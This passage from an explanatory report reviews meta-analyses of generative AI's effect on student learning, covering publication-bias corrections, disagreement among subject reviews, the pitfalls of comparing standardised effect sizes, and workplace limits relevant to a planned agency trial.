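František Bartoš and colleagues tried to correct for missing studies in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which reanalysed 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect fell by about two thirds to 0.20 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. Their prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.5 to 1.9 SD, so the average is almost useless for predicting what will happen in a particular classroom.

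Reviews of single subjects disagree too. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) combines studies of generative AI in maths and adds new ones as they appear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers programming courses. In *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?*, Pedro (2026) discusses a meta-analysis of language learning by Zhang and colleagues and doubts the quality of the studies it includes. O'Neill has selected 44 well-designed experiments for his own meta-analysis, and The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026) gives his preliminary result.

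| What the reviewers averaged | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Language learning, 48 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.76 SD |
| Maths (*LLAMA LIMA*) | 0.52 SD |
| 1,840 effects, adjusted for publication bias (Bartoš and colleagues) | 0.20 SD |
| 14 experiments on AI and learning (Contractor and Reyes) | 0.19 SD |
| Programming, 10 studies | 0.14 SD |
| 44 well-designed experiments (O'Neill, preliminary) | About zero |

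Contractor and Reyes's figure, which leaves out their own experiment, has an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. It is more believable than the figures at the top of the table because Contractor and Reyes used only experiments and named them. But zero is well outside their interval, so their average probably differs from O'Neill's because of which experiments each included. O'Neill's results ranged from very helpful to very harmful.

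The programming average has an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, and some of the variation may depend on whether students could use AI during the test. The maths average has an interval from 0.32 to 0.72, but it combines very different results. The true effects in the maths studies have an estimated standard deviation of 0.42, so most would lie between about −0.3 and 1.3 SD.

Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compares averaging results across every use of AI to asking whether maths education is effective. Reviewers would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether an AI tutor that gives hints raises unaided maths scores more than the same exercises without AI. This may leave only a handful of studies to average, but a school could act on the answer.

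### What one more word per minute is worth

Averaging effects in standard deviations assumes that 0.20 SD means roughly the same thing in each study. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested this for the Center for Global Development in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*. They looked at studies of reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries that measured how many words a child could read correctly in a minute. One extra word per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study.

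An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on the spread of scores as well as the gain. In one study from Yemen, children gained 2.5 words per minute and the effect was 1.12 SD. In a study of third-graders in Nepal, children gained 15.1 words per minute but the effect was 0.63 SD. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 2 words per minute in Yemen and 24 in Nepal. Where most children can barely read, their scores cluster near zero, so dividing even a small gain by the standard deviation can give a large effect size.

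Rossiter and colleagues ranked 85 results by effect size and then by words gained. The result from Yemen fell from 5th place to 58th. The two rankings were still strongly correlated, so effect sizes carry some information, but a donor who funded the programmes with the largest effect sizes would have missed some of the largest gains in reading.

The same problem affects comparisons between AI studies and older trials. Contractor and Reyes describe their effect of 0.28 SD as large compared with Kraft's median of 0.10 SD. But on their test, students without AI gained 1.02 SD from one session of about 33 minutes. If students learn at a steady rate, AI added roughly as much as nine more minutes of study. That is a real benefit, but a gain of 0.28 SD on a year-end exam would be a much larger one, because half an hour of study hardly changes scores on that kind of exam.

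Rossiter and colleagues want researchers to report the raw gain and the spread of scores along with the standardised effect size. Only 23 percent of the 171 papers they checked gave both raw and standardised effects. The agency should report the number of extra correct decisions per week along with the effect size.

### How far the comparison with older software holds

AI differs from the software in the old trials in ways that could make its effects much larger. Fesler and colleagues note that AI tools are developing faster than researchers can evaluate them, so published results usually describe weaker products than the ones on sale. This is a good reason not to treat an old null result as final. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference in average effect between education studies from before and after 2023, but the bias and variation in those studies could easily hide a real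 improvement.

People also use AI without being told to. Teachers had to find time for maths software, and most pupils used it very little. About 75 percent of middle and high school students used AI in 2026, according to Edutopia's *The 10 Most Significant Education Studies of 2026* (2026). A trial of AI is therefore less likely to miss an effect because of low use, but it is harder to find a control group that doesn't use AI. Students who choose to use AI may also want to finish their homework rather than learn from it, in which case heavier use can do more harm.

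A chatbot is also a general tool. An older algebra program could waste a student's time, but a chatbot can also write the student's history essay. It can explain the essay topic too, so it can help or harm students more than older software could. An average effect near zero could combine large gains for some students with large losses for others, and a trial that reports only the average would miss both.

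However, AI is used in the same schools and offices that limited the effects of earlier software. In Tennessee, cancelled sessions and absences reduced the time pupils spent with Khanmigo, as they would have with any other program. John Easton, a former director of the Institute of Education Sciences, told Education Week (2024) that focusing on single programmes could mislead schools into expecting overall improvement from them. In his view, schools need strong leadership and teachers who work together, which a chatbot can't provide by itself.

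Workplaces have similar limits. Suppose one of the agency's applications takes 25 days, 20 of them spent waiting for the applicant to send documents. Even an assistant that eliminated the caseworker's five days would cut the total by only a fifth. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, individual workers spent less time on email, but there was no detectable change in how much work they did.

These limits aren't permanent. The trial will measure the assistant in the agency's current process. If the agency later let applicants use AI to check their forms for missing documents before submitting them, the 20 days of waiting could shrink too. This could matter more than faster drafting, and the agency would need a new trial to measure it.
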